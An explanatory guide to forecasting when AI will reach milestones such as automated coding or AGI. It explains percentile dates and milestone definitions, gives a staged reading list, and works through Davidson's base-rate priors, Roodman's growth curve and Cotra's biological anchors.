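# AI timelines: what to read first, how the main forecasts differ, and how to form your own estimate

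## What a timeline forecast predicts

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or influence, such as doing all the programming at a leading AI company or outperforming people at nearly all work. A forecaster's median date is the date by which they see an even chance of this happening. In 2026, careful forecasters give median dates from 2027 to about 2050.

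Timeline forecasts draw on base rates and economic history, comparisons with the human brain, trends in AI test scores and revenue, mathematical models in which AI speeds up its own development, measurements of that speed-up, surveys and prediction markets, and plain written argument.

At the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary sometime in 2027. They write for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The late end comes from a panel of AI experts, whose answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Part of the gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI is improving, and part comes from the two groups forecasting different events under different conditions. A reader has to account for those differences before judging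 how much the groups disagree.

### Dates as probabilities

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over dates, though headlines usually report only one year from it. Forecasters tend to publish the 10th, 50th (median) and 90th percentiles, which are the dates by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the milestone will have been reached. After the 90th percentile date, there is still a 10% chance that the milestone is reached later or never.

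In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, Eli Lifland forecast in December 2025 when AI will be able to replace a leading company's programmers. Lifland gave a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile, but the 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median. Most timelines are skewed this way because an event that has not yet happened can come only a little sooner than expected but can come much later. Someone who remembers only the 2032 median misses the possibilities that such AI was eighteen months or sixty years away when Lifland made the forecast.

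The same lopsidedness explains why the most likely year (the mode) can fall before the median. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028, 10% on 2029 and 8% on 2030, and spreads the other 47% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, because the running total is 45% at the end of 2029 and 53% at the end of 2030.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Several newspapers then compared that most likely year with the output of the group's newer model and overstated how far the forecasts had moved. The figure they took from the newer model was the date it produces when every input is set to its median value, which can differ from the median of the full distribution. According to the AI Futures Project's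 *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 at the scenario's publication to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035.

Conditional medians are also easy to misread, including the 2050 date at the late end of the 2026 range. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence will exist before 2100. The 2050 date is the median assuming that it does, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and about 60% by 2065, which puts even odds in the later 2050s. This estimate is rough because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly, but the shift from 2050 is larger than the gap between some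 rival forecasts.

### The milestones

The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term "AGI" in its modelling. It instead forecasts a series of narrower milestones, four of which matter most here.

The lowest is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as coding AI that the leading AI company would keep over its human programmers if it had to give up one or the other. The comparison is between AI alone and people alone, so human engineers could still be of some use when an AC arrives. The definition needs careful reading because current practice is already close to it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November 2026.

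The share of code reported in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* measures who typed the code, so it doesn't establish whether Claude is an AC. That depends on how the company would fare without its engineers. If they still decide what to build and catch the worst mistakes, their work may matter more than the remaining tenth of the code suggests.

The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which makes human researchers unnecessary as well. Besides coding ability, it needs research taste, which is skill at choosing and designing experiments and learning from the results. Lifland and colleagues put the threshold roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A SAR must also qualify as an AC, so the first SAR cannot arrive before the first AC.

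Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work, including law and medicine. Superintelligence (ASI) is defined as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. The order of these higher milestones is less certain than that of AC and SAR. An AI could in principle outdo every machine-learning researcher and still be poor at some unrelated trade, and the AI Futures Project admits that its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly.

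Other forecasters use broader terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do almost all cognitive work. Definitions vary so much that a date for "AGI" is close to useless without one. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the project's charts use "AGI" to mean TED-AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires less skill but adds a price limit and requires that the system be on sale. The institute also dates AGI to the year in which most of its panellists agree that it exists, which may be later than the year it arrives.

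High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) come from surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL as the point when machines can do the same for every occupation. The two sound almost identical, but the median forecasts were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Both cover physical work, so robots must be able to wire houses and perform surgery. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses "HLMI" for cognitive tasks only, and its median is 2030.

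Unlike the other terms, transformative AI (TAI) is defined by its effect on the world rather than by its abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI with an effect at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could meet this definition despite glaring gaps in its abilities, but even a brilliant one would not if it never left the laboratory.

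| Milestone | What the AI must do | Limit on cost | Adoption required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | Match the output of a leading AI company's human coders working without AI | 5% of the company's computing power | None |
| SAR | Qualify as an AC, and match the research taste of a staff as skilled as its best member | 1% of the company's computing power for the research part | None |
| TED-AI | Automate 95% of US remote jobs, after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources | Any tenth of those jobs on half of US computing power for AI | None |
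| ASI | Do the same jobs with twice the lead over the best human that the best human has over the median professional | A large technology company's resources | None |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times the cost of human labour | On commercial sale |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Do every task better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | None |
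| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Do every occupation better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | None |
| TAI | No set ability | None | Enough to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did |

### Effective compute

Many forecasts base their dates on effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms.

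Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). They estimate that GPT-4, from 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵, about 67 times as many. Suppose that better algorithms tripled what each operation could achieve over the same years (a made-up figure for illustration). Effective compute would then have grown by 67 × 3, or about 200 times, and matching GPT-4 with the algorithms of GPT-3's day would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

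To get a date, a forecaster estimates how much effective compute a milestone such as AC needs, projects computation and efficiency forward, and finds when their product reaches that amount. Computation depends on chips, electricity and money, while efficiency depends on research, which an AC or a SAR would take over. These two milestones matter so much to forecasters because efficiency might rise faster once AI does the research, even without more chips.

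An algorithm is three times as efficient as another if it reaches equal ability with a third of the computation, so measuring efficiency requires deciding how to measure ability. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this difficulty, and also finds it increasingly doubtful that training computation can be treated as a single number that determines ability. By default, its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research institute Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. In the AI Futures Project's model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of ECI points.

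### Feasibility, deployment and deliberate slowdown

An AI can have an ability for some time before many people use it, and longer before the economy shows the effect. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when widely used products include it, and when it measurably affects the economy, for example through productivity or jobs. Productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the lag may be shorter for AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

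Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both FAOL and HLMI. Even specialists such as Sarma and colleagues misdescribe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. A deployment requirement would help to explain FAOL's late date, and some respondents may have assumed one even though the question didn't include it.

Forecasts also differ in their assumptions about human choices. The prediction of a SAR in 2027 applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, such as one imposed by a government. The AI Futures Project explicitly adopted this condition in August 2026, for forecasts of what happens if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its supplementary materials implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some of its authors assumed none, so its older and newer dates are harder to compare. Grace and colleagues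 asked about HLMI on the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and left respondents to decide whether a treaty limiting AI would count as one. The Forecasting Research Institute's published question has no such condition, so its experts had to allow for pauses, wars and recessions as well as technical difficulty.

Two forecasts based on the same views about the technology can have different medians if only one of them assumes that nobody slows down. For example, a forecaster might see a 60% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent one by then. The overall chance is 75% of 60%, or 45%. The median is therefore 2027 or earlier if the forecast assumes no slowdown, and 2028 or later if it includes the chance of one.

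## What to read, and in what order

Before comparing the dates in two forecasts, a reader should check which milestone each one is for, what data it uses, what feedback it includes, and what it leaves out.

The milestone being forecast matters most, because forecasters use so many different ones. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, Thomas Kwa estimates when more than 99% of AI research and development will be automated. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives 2050 for its much broader version of AGI, so Kwa and the panel could both be right.

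Forecasts often rest on less data than their equations suggest. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced its current model, the AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's parameter values have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kwa likewise describes the inputs to the simpler model as educated guesses, based on other timelines models and on asking around.

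Feedback here means that progress in AI speeds up further progress. A trend line plotted against time includes no feedback. The AI Futures Model includes AI's effect on the speed of AI research, and GATE, a model from Epoch AI, also includes the effect of wider economic growth on AI progress.

Factors left out of a model can shift a forecast by more than a year. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model gave a median date of late 2030 for an Automated Coder, using Eli Lifland's inputs. Lifland's all-things-considered median, which adjusts for what the model leaves out, was mid-2032. Most of that adjustment was for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

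### The reading list

These four short pieces use different methods and take one evening to read. The AI Futures Project's post belongs first because it compares the main ways of forecasting AI and explains why the group prefers its own. Kwa's model comes second. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, so a newcomer can follow how each one affects the forecast date. The Forecasting Research Institute's results come third and add the views of people who built neither model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) goes last because its central number, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, is easier to interpret after seeing how such a number affects a model. The assessment also moved many people towards shorter timelines, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026;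 RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI).

Three of those four pieces lean towards early dates, so the week should begin with a good argument for late ones. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil doubts there will be a rapid intelligence explosion and expects AI revenue growth to slow. After both sides, the next piece to read is Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which covers how well forecasters have done so far. The AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues covers far more researchers than any panel.

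The week also includes METR's latest work on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI completes with a given success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest results. These are worth reading in place of the better-known 2025 chart because METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The November update by Lifland and colleagues comes last because it applies several methods to the same question and shows their answers side by side.

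A reader with a month can take on longer works, though several are out of date. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*, part of a 2021 series of essays, summarizes in one table the expert survey, base rates, economic history and comparisons with the brain that newcomers used to read. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was the best known of these works. Its median of 2050 is now too outdated to adopt, but later models still use its method of estimating a milestone's date from effective compute.

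Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) is useful for seeing how much a forecast can depend on its inputs. It originally pointed to 2040, but according to the AI Futures Project, newer figures for computing and algorithms move the same model's forecast roughly a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Davidson's later report with Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), is still in use. It examines whether AI could improve its own software faster and faster without more hardware. GATE is useful for its treatment of the economy. The last item is a critique of the original *AI 2027* timelines model by the blogger titotal. The AI Futures Project has replaced that model, which delayed its coding forecast by three to five years. It attributes most of the delay to better modelling, not to new evidence,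 so a critique of the modelling is worth reading.

The times below are rough. They come to about an hour and a half for the evening, four hours for the week and nine for the month.

| Stage | Work | Kind of evidence | Part to read | Time | Question to bring | Current or history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, December 2025 | Comparison of methods | The section on other approaches | 15 min | Which method deserves the most weight? | Comparison current, dates overtaken |
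| Evening | Kwa, February 2026 | Mathematical model | All | 10 min | Which of the eight inputs could a measurement settle? | Current |
| Evening | Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Expert panel | Results on AGI and time horizons | 10 min | Would the panel answer differently after November 2026? | Current |
| Evening | METR, November 2026 | Measurement inside a company | Summary, and the table of redacted evidence | 60 min | How much rests on evidence that outsiders cannot see? | Current |
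| Week | Erdil, April 2025 | Written argument | All | 45 min | Which of the reasons have events since weakened? | Argument current, figures dated |
| Week | Epoch AI, on forecasts for 2025 | Scoring of past forecasts | Results | 30 min | Did forecasters err in the same direction each time? | Current |
| Week | Grace and colleagues, survey of 2023 | Survey of researchers | Results on HLMI and FAOL | 60 min | Why do two similar questions give dates 69 years apart? | Partly history |
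| Week | Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Trend in test results | Overview, results and discussion | 60 min | Does skill at tasks with checkable answers carry over to research? | Current |
| Week | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Several extrapolations and a model | Summary and results | 45 min | Which methods would give 2027 without METR's assessment? | Current |
| Month | Karnofsky, 2021 | Overview | The summary table | 15 min | Which kinds of evidence have recent forecasters dropped? | History |
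| Month | Cotra, 2020 | Comparison with the brain | The anchors and the final estimates | 3 hours | What could replace the brain as a yardstick? | History |
| Month | Davidson, 2023 | Mathematical model | The "Long Summary" | 1 hour | Which inputs turned out too low? | History |
| Month | Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Mathematical model | Summary, then the web app | 1 hour | What would make the explosion fizzle out? | Current |
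| Month | GATE, 2025 | Economic model | Overview of the model | 2 hours | How much does the wider economy change the date? | Current |
| Month | titotal, 2025 | Critique of a model | The post and the comments | 90 min | Which objections also apply to the newer model? | History, though some objections may still hold |

Several of these works belong to ongoing series. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel every month, and the AI Futures Project and METR publish updates several times a year. Anyone using this list in 2027 should look for the newest instalment first.

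### Writing down an estimate

A newcomer should write down an estimate before reading anything, then a new one after an evening, a week and a month of reading. Two milestones are enough, one narrow and one broad, such as the Superhuman AI Researcher and the Forecasting Research Institute's version of AGI. Each needs a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile date and a note on whether the estimate allows for a deliberate slowdown. It helps to record which claim in which work caused each revision. If a date moves by five years and the only recorded reason is that the author sounded confident, the reader can move it back.

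The estimate is worth making in two ways, as the chance of reaching the milestone by a fixed year and as the year by which that chance reaches 50%. The AI Futures Project points out that the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave very different forecasts depending on which of these they were asked for. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2035 and then names 2035 as the median has a smaller inconsistency of the same kind, and has to decide which answer to keep.

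Written estimates also make mistakes easier to find. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later, METR had already measured about 12 hours, up from five, though the new measurement was very noisy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

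### Two existing lists

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled its *AI Futurism Reading List* for a fellowship it ran. The core of the list takes four weeks, at under eight hours a week, and the first week covers timelines and takeoff (how quickly AI improves once it is powerful). The exercises are the list's best feature. Readers put their own numbers into the AI Futures Model's web app and share the resulting takeoff forecast. They also compare METR's time horizon with the Epoch Capabilities Index and decide which they would rather extrapolate. Stars mark the readings for people who have only an hour.

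The compiler describes the selection as opinionated and weighted towards subjects that Redwood works on. The timelines week therefore includes a lot about how AI might automate AI research and what would follow. It leaves out surveys of researchers, forecasting panels and Cotra 2020, and lists Davidson's 2023 report as optional, with the remark "somewhat obsoleted by the above". A fellow who read only these pieces could explain why progress might accelerate, but might not learn how much later the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI.

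80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* covers the disagreement better. The list, from a careers advice organisation, includes Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines, *AI 2027*, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which argues that AGI is coming much sooner than many people expect. It also includes a discussion between Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who take contrasting views of how fast AI will progress. Epoch AI's study of whether companies can keep scaling up their systems until 2030 gives the list more on the physical limits to progress than the earlier version, *10 essential resources for understanding advanced AI and its risks*. But most of the eleven works are about the risks of AI or its effects on society, and 80,000 Hours keeps a separate list on when AGI will arrive. None of the works is a survey, and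 the list has no exercises or reading times.

The comments in reading lists go out of date even faster than the works they describe. 80,000 Hours says many people, itself included, think events are unlikely to move as fast as *AI 2027* describes. Lifland and colleagues also judged, in their previous update, that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario. Less than three months later, they calculated from METR's assessment that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

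Neither list includes a source that scores past forecasts. If you are forming your own estimate, this gap matters more than the absence of any one model, because track records are some of the only evidence of how far to trust the forecasters.

### Shared data, colleagues and drafts

Few people forecast AI timelines for a living, and they read and reuse each other's work, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

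Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model of December 2025 both give 2032, for somewhat different milestones. But Kwa based the simpler model on the AI Futures Model and asked Lifland about the reasons for one of its equations. The AI Futures Project based its coding forecast on METR's time horizons, and METR published Kwa's note. The match is good evidence that the AI Futures Project's result doesn't depend on the complexity of its model. However, an error in the assumptions the models share would affect both, so the match is poor evidence that 2032 is right.

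METR's assessment of Anthropic had an even wider influence. Within a week of its publication, Mowshowitz had written a long commentary on it, Lorica (2026) had summarised it in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Lifland and colleagues had moved their forecasts to 2027, giving it as their biggest single reason. All three pieces depend on one investigation of one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Reading them alongside the assessment will help you understand it better, but they don't independently check it.

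People also move between organisations. Cotra, for example, now works at METR. Karnofsky discloses that many of the reports in his table came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then helped to run, so the table's lines of evidence may be less separate than they seem. Outside specialists did review several of the reports. Machine-learning researchers read the one on biological anchors, for instance, and economists read the one on explosive growth.

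Epoch AI wrote its scoring of the 2025 forecasts with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, the group that ran the survey. The survey was partly meant to track whether the world was heading towards something like *AI 2027*, so the AI Futures Project, which published that scenario, had a stake in the outcome. This matters little for the scores, which anyone can check against published results, but it may have affected the choice of survey questions. Critics belong to the same circle, and one commenter under titotal's post says they gave feedback on a draft.

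None of this makes the works unreliable, and drafts usually improve when informed people read them. A reader can note beside each work where its main numbers come from, and count a shared source once. After the evening's reading, Kwa and the AI Futures Project would share one entry, METR's assessment would have another, and the expert panel would have a third. The panel is not fully separate, because the Forecasting Research Institute also asked panelists to predict METR's time horizons and gave them the latest figure as a starting point.

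## Forecasts from base rates, economic history and the brain

Around 2020, the most detailed timeline forecasts made almost no use of what AI systems could do. GPT-3 was new, and few test results went back far enough to extrapolate. Researchers at Open Philanthropy instead used how long ambitious research usually takes, how the world economy has grown since prehistory, and how much computation goes into making a human brain. Karnofsky weighed the results in 2021 and gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Even the expert panel at the late end of the 2026 range now expects AGI no later than Karnofsky expected transformative AI.

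### Counting failed years

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what chance someone should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036 if they had been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI research. Once a year, this person hears how much effort has gone into the field and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what existing programs can do. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

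Laplace's rule of succession gives a quick estimate of an event's chance from its past successes and failures. It treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially considers all values of that chance equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2). There had been 64 failed years by the end of 2020, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021 and about a 20% chance of success by the end of 2036.

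Davidson rejects this answer because, applied in 1956, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten years. Nobody familiar with ambitious research projects should have believed those odds. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

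The remedy is to replace the initial 50% with a more sensible first-trial probability, 1/N. If n trials have failed, the next one succeeds with probability 1/(N + n), so it fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n). The trial after that fails with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together for m further trials, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of no success in m more trials is therefore

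(N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice is N = 300, which gives even odds of success within the first 299 years. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of another 16 without it, to the end of 2036, is 363/379, or 95.8%, so the chance of AGI by then is 4.2%.

If 2026 also ends without AGI, the number of failures rises to 70 and the chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. The median arrival date is then 2395, 369 years away. Each further year without AGI moves the median two years later, because a year has passed and the remaining wait has also grown by a year.

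Davidson chose N by comparing AGI with other projects. One comparison was with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. The median project in a list of 11 successes from the history of science and technology took 75 years. Davidson adjusted for the failures missing from that list and arrived at a conservative estimate of 1/300. Another comparison, with famous mathematical conjectures, gave about 1/170, roughly the chance that mathematicians solve an open one in a given year. It had the best data of the four comparisons Davidson used but was the least relevant. Davidson calls all the arguments fairly weak and favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

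The choice has a limited effect at the optimistic end. Even someone who was almost certain in 1956 that AGI would arrive within a year would have had to give it only a 20% chance of arriving by 2036 after 64 years without it. A pessimistic assumption can lower the forecast without a similar limit. The failures since 1956 are too few to justify a figure well below 5% on their own. Davidson points out that to go that low, a forecaster must have expected from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

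A year is also a crude measure of effort. AI research grew much faster than most fields, so Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. American research as a whole grew at about 4.3% a year, and AI research at about 11%, judging by the number of papers. At 11%, each year contains about two and a half times as many trials as at 4.3%. By 2020, AI research had therefore had the equivalent of 159 ordinary years of trials, and it would have another 40 by 2036. With N still at 300, the chance of success is 1 − 458/498, or about 8%.

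Davidson's third version counts each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Davidson based the conversion between computation and research on OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. The results for AGI by 2036 vary as follows.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
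|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Part of the increase to 15% comes from giving half the weight to a late starting date, on the view that nobody had a real chance of building AGI before computers approached the power of the brain. Davidson then combined the three versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The low settings gave 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100, and the high settings gave 18% and 35%.

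The computation version is now out of date. Davidson cautiously assumed that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, which, with cheaper chips, would buy about 2,000 times as much computation as GPT-3 used. Epoch AI later found that training computation was growing four- to fivefold a year, and at that pace 2,000-fold growth takes a little over five years. The trials that the cautious estimate spread over sixteen years have therefore happened in about a third of that time, and all of them count as failures.

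A more important limitation is that the method deliberately ignores how close current AI systems are to AGI. Davidson warned in 2021 that its near-term probabilities were too high because the best systems of the day were so far from AGI. In 2026 the same omission makes its near-term probabilities look too low. The person in isolation would learn only that another year had passed without AGI, not that AI writes most of a leading company's code.

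### The growth of the world economy

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Open Philanthropy, 2020) fitted a curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. Growth has sped up over that span. Output took thousands of years to double among early farmers and about two decades in the late twentieth century. In Roodman's equation, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and random shocks produce a range of possible futures.

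A curve of this kind reaches infinity at a definite date. Suppose the economy takes 20 years to double, and each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before. The doublings take 20 years, 14, 9.8, 6.9 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into about 67 years. An economy growing at a steady 3.5% a year would take about 20 years for every doubling, so it would never reach infinity.

Real output can't be infinite, so the equation must fail by that date. If the pattern held, growth would be far outside modern experience long before then. According to Karnofsky, Roodman's projection implies explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, by some time between 2043 and 2065. Roodman did not forecast AI, so Epoch AI left his work out of its comparison of timeline models. Steady growth has been the exception over the past twelve thousand years, and forecasters used the work to answer people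 who thought that transformative AI this century was too strange to take seriously.

The main objection is that the acceleration stopped. World growth peaked around the 1960s and has been lower since, which was unlikely under Roodman's own model. Economists can explain the change. For most of history, more output meant more food, more people and so more inventors, who raised output further. That feedback ended when richer families began having fewer children. The estimates for ancient times are also little better than guesses, so the early part of the curve is weak evidence for any particular equation.

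AI could restore the feedback loop between economic growth and research, because a richer economy can build more machines that do research even if people don't have more children. Davidson found this economically plausible in a companion report on explosive growth. But only capable AI would put the economy back on Roodman's curve, so the curve can't be used to predict when such AI will arrive. World growth of about 3% a year in the mid-2020s fits both the view that the old pattern has ended for good and the view that AI will restart it.

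### From the speed of a brain to the cost of training one

The brain's computing power gives forecasters a more concrete benchmark. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and predicted when computers would match it. According to the AI Futures Project, Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

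A computer as fast as a brain is of little use without the right program. AI developers now produce that program by training, which takes vastly more computation than running the result for a second. Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors therefore estimated the computation needed to train a transformative model, then the year a developer could afford it. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview about the report, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast.

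Nobody knew how much training such a model would need, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology. Epoch AI gives the following medians, in floating-point operations (FLOP) with 2020 algorithms, and the weight Cotra put on each comparison.

| Anchor | What it compares training to | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | All the computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
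| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network as powerful as the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
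| Evolution | All the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. Davidson used an estimate that matching the brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher, because human engineers usually build things less efficiently than nature does and because a figure near 10²⁴ would have implied that some systems that already existed had a good chance of being transformative. The adjustment was clearly in the right direction, since GPT-4 took about twenty times the unadjusted figure to train and did not make the world economy grow ten times as fast.

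Cotra gives most of the weight to the neural network anchors, which differ only in their effective horizon length, the amount of experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but a model learning to run a company might have to wait months. The longer the wait, the more computation each lesson takes. (This is not the same as METR's time horizon.) Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds and called the horizon length the largest uncertainty in the report.

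### One anchor worked through to a date

Cotra made three further assumptions to turn a requirement into a date. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. By 2025, five years of better algorithms would have cut this about fourfold, to 7.5 × 10³³. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so a billion dollars would buy 4 × 10²⁶. The requirement is about 19 million times larger, which is 24 doublings. Better algorithms and falling prices each close 0.4 of a doubling a year, and rising spending closes 0.5, for a total of 1.3. At that rate the gap would close in a little under 19 years, but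 spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s, so it closes slightly later, in the mid-2040s.

The long-horizon and evolution anchors pull the middle of Cotra's combined distribution somewhat above the middle of this anchor. That much compute takes a few years longer to afford, so the median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. The model gave an 8% chance by 2030 and 78% by 2100.

Epoch AI's staff rated the available models and gave half of the total weight to Cotra's model and 28% to Davidson's base rates. Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE use Cotra's anchors to set their training requirements.

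Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved the median forecast for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. AI had progressed faster than Cotra expected, and training on short horizons looked more promising. Cotra had also adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, so the shift reflects both new evidence and the changed definition.

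### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, had attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. Yudkowsky argued that how much computation AGI needs depends on what its builders know. Evolution was a very wasteful way to produce intelligence, and the brain's design differs from an AI's, so in Yudkowsky's view neither the computation evolution used nor the computation the brain uses constrains how much engineers will need. Yudkowsky also expected the decisive advance to be a new way of building AI, which a forecast that assumes steady improvement in algorithms could not represent. In one of the essay's imaginary dialogues, a character called OpenPhil insists that researchers have now found the method that will lead to AGI, unlike the people who thought so before.

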